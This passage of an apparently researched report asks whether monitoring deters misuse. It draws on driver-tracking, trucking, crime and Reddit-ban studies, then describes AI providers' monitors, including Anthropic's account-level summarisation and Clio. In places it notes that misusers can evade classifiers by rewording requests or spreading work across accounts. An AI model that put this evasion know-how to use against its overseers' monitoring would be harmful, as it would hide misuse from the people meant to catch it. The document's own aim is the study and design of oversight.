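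The $93 reflects concern about privacy, the effort of driving more carefully, the nuisance of fitting a device and any mistaken ideas people had about the programme. The data can't separate these, so the figure isn't the price of privacy alone. For example, somebody who refused because the beeping would annoy them counts the same as somebody who didn't want a company to know where they sleep.

Safer drivers disliked tracking less, so the volunteers were an even safer group than the discounts alone would have attracted. This pattern probably does not carry over to AI, where honest lawyers and doctors could easily be the people who mind monitoring most.

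The insurer couldn't charge untracked customers enough to force the unravelling that Milgrom's theory predicts, because many of them would have left. Jin and Vasserman calculated that the most profitable surcharge for refusing tracking was only 2.7 percent.

Drivers were slow to leave for other reasons, though. The average customer gave up $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper rival, about three times the estimated dollar value of their dislike of tracking. An insurer with customers like these can impose a lot that they dislike before they leave.

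### Which tracked drivers stayed with their insurer

In the programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, 86 percent of customers who had signed up for tracking renewed after the first year, compared with 77 percent of untracked customers. But tracked customers had earned a permanent discount that other insurers wouldn't necessarily match, and they were almost ten years younger on average (39 against 49), so their higher renewal rate doesn't show that they enjoyed being tracked.

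Renewal rates varied widely with how long drivers kept the device. Among those who kept it for the full 26 weeks, 90 percent renewed. The rate was 73 percent for those who removed it in week 11 or 12, just after learning their updated discount, and 77 percent for those who removed it later. Of the 1,159 people who stopped using it within ten weeks, before they had earned any lasting discount, 44 percent renewed.

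These early quitters are the closest in the data to customers driven away by monitoring, and they don't look like bad drivers. They were a little older than the people who stayed and had slightly better ratings on the insurer's conventional measure of risk. The researchers can only guess at their reasons, which might include privacy, inconvenience and the constant beeping. The people who left in weeks 11 and 12 better fit the usual suspicion that quitters are bad drivers. Their driving had improved less and their updated discounts were smaller, at 7.4 percent against 9.1 percent. So people who quit before hearing their results seem to have had different reasons from people who quit just afterwards, and a company that treated both groups as suspect would be wrong about many of the early quitters. In Jin and Vasserman's data, the drop-outs as a whole made only 4 percent fewer claims than people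 who had refused tracking from the start.

Jin and Vasserman found that, when deciding whether to stay with the insurer, tracked drivers who had earned a discount were less sensitive to the renewal price than untracked drivers, while those who had earned no discount or faced a surcharge were more sensitive. This helps explain why the insurer rarely imposed surcharges, since many of the risky drivers it had just identified would have switched insurers.

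All these figures come from programmes that tracked drivers for only a few months. Customers might be less loyal if tracking lasted as long as the policy, as it does under Progressive's newest terms.

### What rivals gained and lost

A tracked driver's score was valuable to the insurer because other companies didn't have it. Progressive's chief executive, quoted by Reimers and Shiller, said that customers who received a substantial discount were 40 percent more likely than usual to stay. They were also very profitable, because their discounts, though large, didn't fully reflect how much safer they were. In a 2014 filing, claims from Progressive's safest group of tracked drivers came to 31 cents for each dollar of premium, less than half the industry average of 64 cents.

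Competition greatly reduced these profits. Reimers and Shiller found that the first insurer to offer tracking in a state initially raised its profits by about 14 percent. Once three or four rivals had launched programmes, the gain fell below 1 percent. Later entrants made no significant gain.

Their explanation depends on whether an insurer tracks drivers to change how they drive or only to find out who is safe. Take a fairly safe driver whose accidents cost the insurer $300 a year, and assume that enough extra care would prevent all of them. If the driver would dislike taking that much care as much as losing $200 a year, constant tracking creates $100 of value for the two to share. If the figure is $400, constant tracking is wasteful, and the insurer should track the driver once, learn that they are safe and then stop. The data it collected then give it a lasting advantage, because a rival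 would have to track the driver again. Old data give no such advantage when the purpose of tracking is to make people drive carefully, because last year's data can't affect how anybody drives today. Similarly, an AI provider can learn something about a customer from a single identity check, but it has to keep monitoring to deter misuse.

Jin and Vasserman simulated what would happen if the insurer had to share its tracking data with competitors. They compared this with the prices the insurer actually charged and with the prices that would have earned it the most.

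| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Data shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for signing up | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Tracked drivers as a share of the market | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Consumers' gain per driver per year, relative to actual prices | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Total gain, including insurers' profits | – | $8.40 | $2.90 |

An insurer that keeps the data to itself can afford a large discount for signing up, because it expects to earn the money back at renewal. If rivals can see the scores, they can make offers to the safe drivers without having paid to find them. The insurer then cuts the discount, and fewer people join. Jin and Vasserman conclude that compulsory sharing would leave consumers worse off. That is true compared with the insurer's most profitable pricing, but compared with what it was actually charging, sharing leaves consumers slightly better off.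 The simulation also assumes that people dislike tracking as much as they did when one company held the data. Some drivers would presumably object more to a device that reported to every insurer in the market.

Even the programme as it existed had a net benefit, according to the same model. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, reports a total benefit of about $13 per driver per year, two-thirds of it from safer driving. That figure accounts for rival insurers' losses and for participants' dislike of tracking, because they chose to take part. Compulsory monitoring, which most AI users face, would add the harm to people who dislike it too much to volunteer.

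### People who intend harm

Almost none of these drivers were trying to cause an accident, so the results don't show how monitoring would affect someone who makes a living from fraud.

A driver who stages collisions for the insurance money would be missing from the data, because they can decline the device, as most honest customers did. The 30 percent improvement comes from people who had agreed to be monitored, knew roughly what the insurer was looking for and were willing to be judged on it. An AI provider that monitors everyone by default will be watching many people who would have declined, including nearly all of those it most wants to catch.

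The rise in claims after tracking ended is discouraging too. These drivers had no particular reason to resist, yet much of their extra care disappeared within months. A fraudster doesn't have to wait for monitoring to end, because they can switch to an unmonitored model at any time. A study like Jin and Vasserman's wouldn't detect that kind of switch, because each policy covered one driver and one car. If that driver borrowed a friend's car and drove recklessly, any claim would probably go to the friend's insurer.

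The same study would be difficult to run on AI users. Jin and Vasserman could measure the effect of tracking because claims kept arriving after drivers removed the devices. When an AI provider stops monitoring an account, it also stops counting that account's misuse, so it can't compare misuse with and without monitoring. It would need an outside measure of harm, such as banks' reports of fraud, and would have to link those reports to its own customers by collecting still more information about lawful users. A provider could instead introduce monitoring in one country at a time and compare national fraud losses, as Reimers and Shiller did with road deaths. That would expose less about individuals, but the comparison would be less reliable because fraudsters can rob people in other countries, whereas cars do most of their damage in the state where they are registered.

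## Randomised trials of feedback and rewards for drivers

The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study simultaneously recorded drivers, gave them feedback and paid them. A randomised trial can separate the effects of each. Researchers record every driver and randomly assign some to also receive feedback, money or both, so the groups should be similar at the start. For AI users, the effect of recording alone matters most, because AI providers rarely offer feedback or payment.

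### The evidence in 2015

By 2015 several British insurers were selling young drivers policies that tracked their driving, which suggested the insurers thought tracking worked. The Department for Transport asked the Transport Research Laboratory to check whether it did. *Provision of telematics research* (Tong, Lloyd and colleagues, 2015) found no study that directly measured the effect of tracking on young drivers' accident rates. Most of the evidence on accidents came from company vehicles. Those studies reported reductions of 0 to 30 percent, with perhaps the most reliable pointing to 20 percent.

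Even the company studies had serious weaknesses. Many were short, and they did not properly account for how much people drove or what their managers did with the data. If a manager starts calling in everyone with a bad score, that may improve driving more than the device does. Tong and colleagues also described an "installation effect", in which driving improves when the device is installed and later returns to normal. A trial that stops after a month would miss that later decline.

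### Recording without consequences

An early Dutch trial may have picked up an installation effect. In *Pay-as-you-Drive Vehicle Insurance as a Tool to Reduce Crash Risk*, Bolderdijk and Steg (2011) analysed 141 drivers under 30 whose cars carried satellite trackers for eight months. During the middle four months, about 100 of them could earn up to €50 a month off their insurance, mostly by keeping to speed limits, and could check their record on a website. The other 40 or so knew they would get €200 at the end however they drove. The table gives the share of distance that each group drove at least 6 percent over the limit, outside rush hours.

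| | Nov–Dec (no rewards) | Jan–Feb (rewards) | Mar–Apr (rewards) | May–June (no rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers offered rewards | 18.6% | 17.7% | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| Comparison group | 17.9% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

The comparison group's speeding rose by 1.8 percentage points between the first two months and March–April. If the rewarded group had followed the same trend, its speeding would have reached 20.4 percent. Instead it was 17.6 percent, so the financial rewards reduced speeding by about 14 percent. After the rewards ended, it rose to 20.5 percent, almost exactly what it would have been without them.

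The comparison group may have got worse partly because the weather improved in spring. But Bolderdijk and Steg point out that the increase began in the middle of winter, and they suspect that drivers were careful at first because of the tracker and then forgot about it. This is only a plausible guess, because with so few drivers the winter increase wasn't statistically significant.

A much larger American trial found no drift among drivers who were only recorded. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, recruited 1,449 drivers through Facebook and Instagram and recorded them with a phone app for 24 weeks. Nobody received feedback for the first six weeks. For the next 12, three groups received weekly text messages about their driving and could earn up to $100 for driving safely, while a fourth was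 only recorded. The fourth group's average score was 76.2 out of 100 before, during and after those 12 weeks.

Recording either had no effect on these drivers or improved their driving from the first day onward. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, because everyone knew about the app and there was no unrecorded group. The Asian car rental experiment, in which people drove less harshly with the device on, suggests that recording can have some effect. The American trial does show that people who know they are being recorded can still improve a good deal when feedback and money are added. The other three groups scored between 78.8 and 79.4, sped 11 to 13 percent less than the recorded-only group, and braked hard 16 to 21 percent less.

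About half of the drivers who were only recorded agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, although their scores hadn't changed. An AI provider that surveyed its users about monitoring might get answers that similarly overstate its benefits.

### Feedback and money

Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, came closest to separating the effect of feedback from that of money. Their 2,020 participants were Progressive customers who already had its tracking app. The app measured how long they held their phones while driving, but at the time this didn't affect what they paid for insurance. For seven weeks, the app recorded the comparison group as usual, with no feedback on phone use and no reward for reducing it. A second group received weekly messages comparing them with similar drivers. A third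 could earn up to $50 at the end, and a fourth got both the messages and the $50 offer. Two more groups got the messages and weekly payments, which the app presented as money they would lose if they used their phones too much.

Combining messages with the delayed $50 reduced phone use by 15 percent, or 38 seconds per hour of driving. Combining them with weekly payments that had the same maximum reduced it by 21 percent. Doubling the money reduced it by 16 percent, so larger payments didn't help. Drivers could have cheated by telling the app they had been passengers, but the results held when the researchers ignored such corrections.

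Messages and the delayed reward may well each have had a modest effect that the trial was too small to confirm. The estimated reductions were 22 seconds for messages alone and 18 seconds for the reward alone. Neither was statistically significant, but they add up to 40 seconds, close to the 38-second reduction for the two together. Delgado and colleagues' conclusion that neither changed behaviour on its own is therefore a little too strong.

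Feedback can work without money if it is demanding enough. In *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied 1,653 Progressive customers who were fairly heavy phone users. Everyone, including the comparison group, learned about the risks. One group also received a phone mount, tips, weekly goals and a competition with other drivers, and reduced phone use by 20.5 percent over ten weeks. Adding money raised the reduction to 27.6 percent.

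The content of the message matters too. *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in India of an app that scored every driver after each trip and paid nobody for driving well. Every three days, some drivers also got a message comparing their latest score with their personal best, their average or their previous trip. The main analysis covers 529 drivers. Messages about the personal best or average raised scores by about 4.5 points out of 100 compared with a group that got neutral messages. Messages about the previous trip had no effect, perhaps because a single trip's score varies too much to serve as a target.

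About half of that 4.5-point advantage came from a 2.3-point drop in the comparison group's average. Those drivers still got a score after every trip, but nothing depended on it, and the scores alone apparently didn't keep them driving carefully.

Drivers also seem to try to improve whatever the feedback presents as a problem. In the 2025 trial, phone use didn't improve in any group, despite the offer of $100. Ebert and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The average driver scored 93 for avoiding the phone and only 71 for speed, so phone use looked like the smaller problem, although drivers were holding a phone for about 6 percent of their driving time. The money also gave drivers little reason to improve, since those in the three feedback groups earned, on average, only $2.67 more than the recorded-only drivers would have earned under the same rules.

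### The worst drivers

For AI misuse, the effect on the worst offenders matters more than the average effect, and the trials' results on this conflict. In Delgado and colleagues' trial, the quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not significantly change, while the next-heaviest quarter improved a lot. That comparison was exploratory, and the heaviest users may have thought they couldn't meet the target, which was to do better than the typical driver.

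*Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) describes an experiment in which Uber gave randomly chosen drivers a dashboard covering each of their trips. The other drivers got only the weekly summary that everyone already received. The dashboard improved driving, mainly among drivers who had been in the bottom 10 percent.

Uber also warns drivers whose passenger ratings fall too low, and eventually removes them if the ratings keep falling. This is fairly close to how AI providers warn and ban users. Athey and colleagues found that driving improved substantially after a warning, even a first warning sent long before removal was likely. But Uber didn't choose whom to warn at random, and people tend to recover from an unusually bad run anyway. Drivers also risk losing their income, a much heavier penalty than most chatbot bans.

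### After the feedback and rewards end

The four trials that kept recording after feedback or rewards ended are evenly split on whether the improvement lasted.

| Trial | Length of feedback or rewards | Follow-up | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolderdijk and Steg | 4 months | 2 months | Improvement gone |
| Delgado and colleagues | 7 weeks | About 40 days on average | No significant improvement left |
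| Ebert and colleagues, 2024 | 10 weeks | 25 to 65 days | Improvement lasted |
| Ebert and colleagues, 2025 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | Improvement mostly lasted |

Practice at driving differently may explain why the effects lasted in some trials and not in others. The two trials with lasting effects sent people regular messages and tips on how to change their driving. Most of the Dutch drivers never opened the feedback website in the first two months, so they were probably slowing down for the money alone. The length of the trials doesn't explain the difference, since the Dutch rewards ran for longest and had no lasting effect. All four trials were too short to show much about habits a year later, and everybody was still being recorded during the follow-up. The Indian trial ended without a follow-up of this kind.

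None of these trials shows that tracking prevented accidents. Delgado and colleagues had no claims data. In the 2025 trial, about 5 percent of drivers in every group reported a crash, but with so few crashes, a worthwhile reduction could easily have gone undetected. Choudhary and colleagues say that their messages would add nearly 1.8 years to the time between accidents, but that figure comes from a business partner's formula for converting scores into accidents. Research on teenagers is a reason to be cautious about such conversions. *Behavior Change for Youth Drivers* reports that teenagers tend to drive more safely if they think their parents might look at the recordings, yet the recording systems did not reduce crashes in randomised trials.

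### A trial of monitoring notices for AI users

Together, the driving trials raise the possibility that monitoring detects AI misuse without deterring it when users don't notice the monitoring or it carries no consequence. An AI provider could test this by monitoring everyone in the same way and varying only what it tells them. It could then count misuse in every group.

A provider could randomly split new users into three groups. The first would learn about monitoring only from the usual terms and privacy policy, which many people don't read. The second would see a short notice at sign-up and monthly afterwards, explaining that software checks conversations for misuse and that staff may read some of them. The third would see the same notice with a sentence about consequences, such as losing the account. If the proposition is right, only the third group should misuse the model noticeably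 less. If the plain notice works just as well, awareness of monitoring is enough. If all three groups behave alike, the provider is catching misusers without discouraging them, at least with notices of this kind.

Serious misuse is rare, so the trial would have to be large. If one new account in 1,000 is used for confirmed misuse within three months, the provider would need about 350,000 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. That is feasible for the biggest companies but not for a small one.

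A trial of warnings would need far fewer people, because those who have already broken a rule are more likely to break one again. The trial could enrol users just after the model refuses their request for a threatening message. Half would see only the refusal, and half would also get a warning that names the rule and the penalty for breaking it again. If 30 percent of those who see only the refusal try something similar within three months, about 3,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 27 percent among those warned. The provider should exclude requests that suggest imminent danger and handle them as it normally would.

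The hardest part would be measuring misuse fairly. People who have seen a notice may disguise their requests better, which would reduce flags without reducing harm. Reviewers could check for this by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations without knowing which group each account belongs to, but this would expose the private material of people who have done nothing suspicious. The provider could sample only users who agree, though misusers would presumably decline. Reports from victims and banks would be less intrusive, but only a few could be traced to an account.

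The provider should also count how many lawful users leave or stop asking about sensitive subjects such as their health. The trial should run for at least six months. Halfway through, the provider should switch off the notices for a random half of the people who had been seeing them, to find out whether any effect lasts after the notices stop. Even with this trial, the provider couldn't tell misusers who give up from those who move to another model.

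## Studies of displacement among truck drivers, offenders and online communities

Researchers in some other fields have checked what people did instead when monitoring or enforcement hindered them. The most useful case for AI providers is a US rule on truck drivers' working hours. Unlike the insurance programmes, it made monitoring compulsory, and many of the drivers it covered strongly objected.

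### The electronic logging rule

American truck drivers may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour window and must then take ten hours off, as FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* explains. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, federal law has required nearly all of them to use an electronic logging device, which is much harder to manipulate. Inspectors check the logs at the roadside, and from 1 April 2018 drivers without a device faced tougher penalties. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, because fewer drivers would be exhausted.

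Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether the rule had made trucking safer. They used data from four million roadside inspections and all the crashes in federal records between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a comparison group and applied difference-in-differences, the method that Jin and Vasserman used on insurance claims.

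The rule reduced violations of the hours limits by 43 percent among carriers with a single truck, most of them drivers who own their vehicle. But these carriers' violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often, rose by 26 percent. Small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers, and may have increased. A regulator that counted only hours violations would have judged the rule a clear success and missed the rise in unsafe driving.

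The three researchers published some of the raw figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Before the rule, inspectors found intentional hours violations, such as false logs, in 10.6 percent of inspections of owner-operators. The figure fell to 8.0 percent in the first few months of the rule and 6.0 percent once penalties rose. It then levelled off, and the researchers suspect inspections are too rare to deter everyone. In Becker's terms, the device made a violation easier to prove, but a driver still had little chance of being inspected on any given day.

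Over the same months, owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356, an increase of more than 40 percent. The 26 percent estimate is probably more reliable, because the raw figures also reflect changes unrelated to the devices, such as growth in freight. Stricter policing of speeding alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have affected large carriers similarly, and their violations went up by only 6.5 percent.

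### Whether crashes increased

The evidence on crashes is less clear. Between 2017 and 2018, owner-operators' weekly accidents rose by 11.6 percent, while those of large carriers fell slightly. An early version of the study estimated that the rule was causing between 2,290 and 3,266 extra crashes a year, according to Land Line's *A year later, a preliminary study says the ELD mandate hasn’t improved* (2019). The published version is more cautious. Land Line belongs to an association of owner-operators that had opposed the rule, but its article also reports that weekly crashes across the industry rose from 1,717 before the rule to 1,912 during light enforcement, then fell to 1,703 under strict enforcement. The light enforcement period ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter weather might account for much of the temporary rise.

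Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, also used a difference-in-differences design and found that the rule had not reduced road deaths and might have raised them. Neither of the two studies found the promised safety benefit, which is fairly good evidence that the benefit was small or absent, at least early on. The evidence that the devices made the roads more dangerous is much weaker.

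### Why drivers hurried

Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile or by the load. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains that this gives them a reason to drive as many miles as they legally can in their permitted hours. The logging device limited their hours but did not change how they were paid.

Suppose a driver averages 55 miles per hour on a 660-mile trip, which takes 12 hours. With a paper logbook, the driver could write down 11. With a logging device, the driver must either average 60 miles per hour or stop 55 miles short and wait ten hours. At $2.34 a mile, the average rate FreightWaves reported about five years after the rule began, those 55 miles are worth about $129 before fuel and other costs. The driver could also lose the next job because of the late delivery.

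Delays make the problem worse because the 14-hour window keeps running while the truck is parked. FreightWaves followed Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple who drive together, as they collected a load of eggs in Minnesota. They came on duty at 9 a.m., but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m., and they had to finish a six-hour drive by 11 p.m. They arrived with time to spare, but a bad traffic jam could have made them miss the next morning's appointment. Other drivers told Scott that they would be "racing against the clock". A 2018 federal study found that each additional 15 minutes of waiting raised the expected crash rate by 6.2 percent. This is consistent with drivers rushing after delays, although they might also crash more often because they are tired or frustrated.

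This exchange could easily reduce safety. In an older federal study of 967 truck crashes, investigators judged that fatigue was present in 13 percent and that the driver was going too fast for the conditions in 22.9 percent. A crash could have several factors, and the investigators did not show that any of them was the cause. Still, many of the old hours violations were probably fairly harmless. Lee Schmitt admitted driving over the limit but insisted that nearly everyone went to bed when they were tired. Scott argues that a driver should be able to drive another 15 to 30 minutes to reach a safer place to stop. If the device replaced half an hour of slightly late driving with a whole day of hurried driving, each new violation did more harm than the one it replaced, so r exceeds 1 in the formula for total harm.

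### The dispute over speeding

Steve Bryan, the chief executive of the trucking data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Bryan compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and described a "very dramatic" fall in speeding violations across the industry. Bryan credited telematics systems, which report a truck's speed to its managers. Many carriers had bought these systems along with their logging devices.

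Bryan's comparison had no control group and covered all carriers, while Scott and colleagues found the problem mainly among small ones. Both could be right. Managers at a large carrier can see that a driver is speeding and tell them to slow down, but a driver who owns the only truck has no manager. Speeding may therefore have fallen where someone was monitoring it and risen elsewhere, which would support the displacement explanation, although neither side tested it directly. Any industry-wide fall doesn't seem to have lasted. Federal figures quoted by FreightWaves show the share of drivers with speeding violations rising from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023.

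### Avoiding the inspectors

Some carriers have found ways around the monitoring itself. In November 2026 federal regulators took 133 logging devices off their approved register, the most they had ever removed at once, and alleged that some suppliers had helped carriers falsify records. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, notes that manufacturers certify their own devices. The rule also exempts trucks with engines built before 2000, which gives carriers a reason to keep old vehicles. Scott and colleagues suggested investigating whether carriers do this.

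Other drivers wait until the inspectors have gone. Authorities announce some inspection campaigns months in advance. The University of Arkansas article *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week’s Inspection Blitz* reports Balthrop and Scott's finding that 14 to 16 percent of single-truck carriers stay off the road during these campaigns. An earlier version of their study, covered in *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say*, used data from nearly ten million inspections. The carriers that stopped work tended to be small or to have old equipment that would have been expensive to repair. Unannounced campaigns changed neither compliance nor avoidance.

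If an AI provider announces a new check, the users with the most to hide can likewise stay away until it ends. But most monitoring of AI users is permanent, so they can instead go elsewhere for good.

### Reviews of ordinary crime

Truck drivers can switch from one offence to another without leaving the driver's seat. Switching usually takes more effort for burglars and car thieves, and the evidence suggests that many of them don't do it.

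In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier in particular places, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for side effects, and together they contained 574 such checks (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Appendix A*). Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement or with its opposite, a diffusion of benefits. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent.

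These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that 26 percent of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. A check in which two burglaries moved to the next street counts the same as one in which 200 did. To judge the size of the effect, Guerette and Bowers used 13 studies with enough data to compare the crimes prevented in the target area with any increase nearby. Where crime moved, the increase was usually smaller than the reduction, so the schemes still had a net benefit.

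A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, looked at areas larger than the few streets that police call hot spots. It covered 43 studies, none of them randomised, and included 20 in a statistical synthesis. Displacement was uncommon in these larger areas too, which partly answers the worry that researchers had missed offenders who moved a bit further than the next neighbourhood.

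Researchers can still overlook displacement if they don't know where to look. A car thief who switches to card fraud, for example, would reduce car crime without raising the neighbourhood's burglary or theft figures. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes Guerette and Bowers' figures for police forces, advises using them only as a general guide.

The more important problem for AI is that displacement in these studies takes offenders a lot of effort. If a car park hires guards, a thief must find another with cars worth stealing, learn its layout and accept unfamiliar risks. Someone who took the occasional unlocked car might well stop. An AI user who receives a warning does not need to travel or learn a new neighbourhood. The low displacement rates in the crime reviews are therefore probably a better guide to impulsive misuse than to organised fraud, and even for impulsive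 misuse they may be too low.

### Communities that Reddit banned

Online communities can move more easily than burglars can. Reddit is a large discussion site made up of user-run forums on particular subjects. It has closed some of these forums for repeatedly breaking its rules, and several studies have looked for their members elsewhere.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), studied the Reddit forums r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, whose members called themselves involuntarily celibate and often expressed hatred of women. When Reddit imposed sanctions, both groups set up independent websites and urged members to follow. The researchers measured how activity changed after the move and compared individual users' posts before and after it.

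Many members did not move to the new sites, both of which had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the forums they replaced. Some people on the new sites may never have belonged to the Reddit forums, so the number who moved could be even lower. But those who moved from r/The_Donald wrote posts with more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. The study did not find a comparable change among the Incels users. The r/The_Donald group moved in 2020, a US election year, so political events may have contributed to the change in tone.

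Whether a ban like this reduces harm depends on how many people move and how much worse they become. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each write one abusive post a day. If 400 of them move and double their output, and the rest stop, the total falls from 1,000 a day to 800. Those who move would have to write two and a half times as many as before to cancel out the benefit. Abusive posts on an obscure website also reach fewer strangers and attract fewer recruits, but a small, angry group might be more likely to plan something violent, and post counts don't show which of these effects matters more.

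How many people move seems to depend partly on whether they have somewhere suitable to go. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) highlights the state of the receiving site, using the example of Voat, a now-defunct imitation of Reddit with few rules. Voat was very small in 2015, when Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking overweight people. By 2018, when Reddit banned forums devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, Voat had grown and already had several QAnon groups. An earlier comparison of the two bans by Monti, Cinelli and colleagues found that the QAnon community was more resilient. Its members may also have been more committed, so Voat's growth may not be the only reason. But if it did contribute, the same ban would become less effective as the alternatives improve. This is a particular concern for AI, where the alternatives have been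 improving quickly.

Complaints about a ban are a poor measure of how many people leave. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined Voat after several of Reddit's interventions and found that activity on Voat, talk of migrating there and the wider reaction to Reddit's policies did not always rise together. The study did not match users across the two sites, so it could not count migrants. An AI provider estimating displacement from forum posts about switching models would have the same difficulty.

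Some members of banned groups turn to recovery forums. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) followed two forums from the "manosphere", a loose network of online groups hostile to feminism. After Reddit banned r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, more of their members began posting in r/exredpill, a forum for people who want to leave such movements. The increase was much larger after the r/MGTOW ban. Activity in the recovery forum then gradually declined but stayed above its earlier level. Only a minority of members began posting there, and some of them may have joined another extreme site as well. Still, the finding suggests that not everyone who loses access to something harmful looks for a replacement.

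### How close the substitute was

The three cases differ in how close and cheap the substitute was, and this may explain much of the difference in displacement.

| People affected | Nearest substitute | Cost of using it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers for small carriers | Driving faster | Some risk of a fine or crash | Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving, no detectable fall in crashes |
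| Ordinary offenders | Another place, target or method | Time, travel and unfamiliar risks | Displacement in about a quarter of checks, usually smaller than the gain |
| Members of banned forums | A website with fewer rules | Little effort, but a smaller audience | Less activity overall, more toxicity in one of two groups |

Displacement offset the benefit most among truckers, whose substitute was the easiest to reach. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, especially as the researchers measured different things. Truckers also had a stronger motive to switch than most forum members, because their income depended on finishing the trip.

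Of these groups, banned online communities most closely resemble AI misusers. In both cases a company withdraws a service, people can reach another with fewer rules in minutes, and the worst users may behave worse once they get there. But the comparison probably understates how many AI misusers would move, because a forum member who moves alone loses the other people who made the forum worth visiting, while a fraudster can switch to another AI model without needing anyone else to move. Only evidence from AI users can show how far a weaker or less convenient model would hold the fraudster back.

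The truckers are a better comparison for people who stay with the same provider and earn money from misuse. Monitoring doesn't reduce what a fraudster can earn, just as the logging device didn't change drivers' pay. If a provider's classifiers react to certain words or to many similar requests, a fraudster has a reason to change the wording or spread the work across several accounts, which may take little more effort than driving faster. Flagged requests would then fall, as hours violations did, while the fraud continued in a form the provider wasn't measuring.

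## AI companies' records of detected misuse

Providers use classifiers to judge individual requests. Because misusers can reword a request or spread a job over many requests, providers also use models to summarise each account's activity and look for patterns across many accounts. They have published a fair amount about these methods and about how many accounts they ban, but much less about how often they are wrong.

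### Summaries of an account's activity

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking buttons and filling in forms. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* why it would have been hard to monitor with classifiers alone. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by generating fake clicks. Each click looks the same either way, so scoring requests one at a time doesn't reveal a click farm.

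Anthropic therefore added a two-stage system. A model first condenses each exchange into a short summary of what the user seemed to want and what came of it. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can read them together and write a report on the whole account. The report describes the kinds of use, assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that support it. If a staff member agrees that the report points to a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

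When staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals, they judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough. At that rate, a report that draws on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough. The reports are harder to check than the summaries because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice but give no percentage.

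The system can also catch misuse that its instructions don't mention, as when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. But apart from Anthropic's own testers, the most harmful users it found in those early months were posting some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Summarising users' requests reduces privacy because a model writes down what each user appears to be trying to do, including the great majority who are doing nothing wrong. A page summarising someone's last 300 requests could easily be more revealing than any one of them. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations.

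### Clio

To find patterns across many users, Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
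4. Clio arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can colour the clusters by size, growth or how often the safety classifiers flagged them.

Four measures protect privacy. Anthropic instructs the model to leave private details out of its notes on each conversation and out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each, so a provider could afford to run Clio on a large share of its traffic.

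Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This shows that Clio sorts conversations well by topic, but recognising misuse is harder, and real conversations are probably messier than invented ones. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

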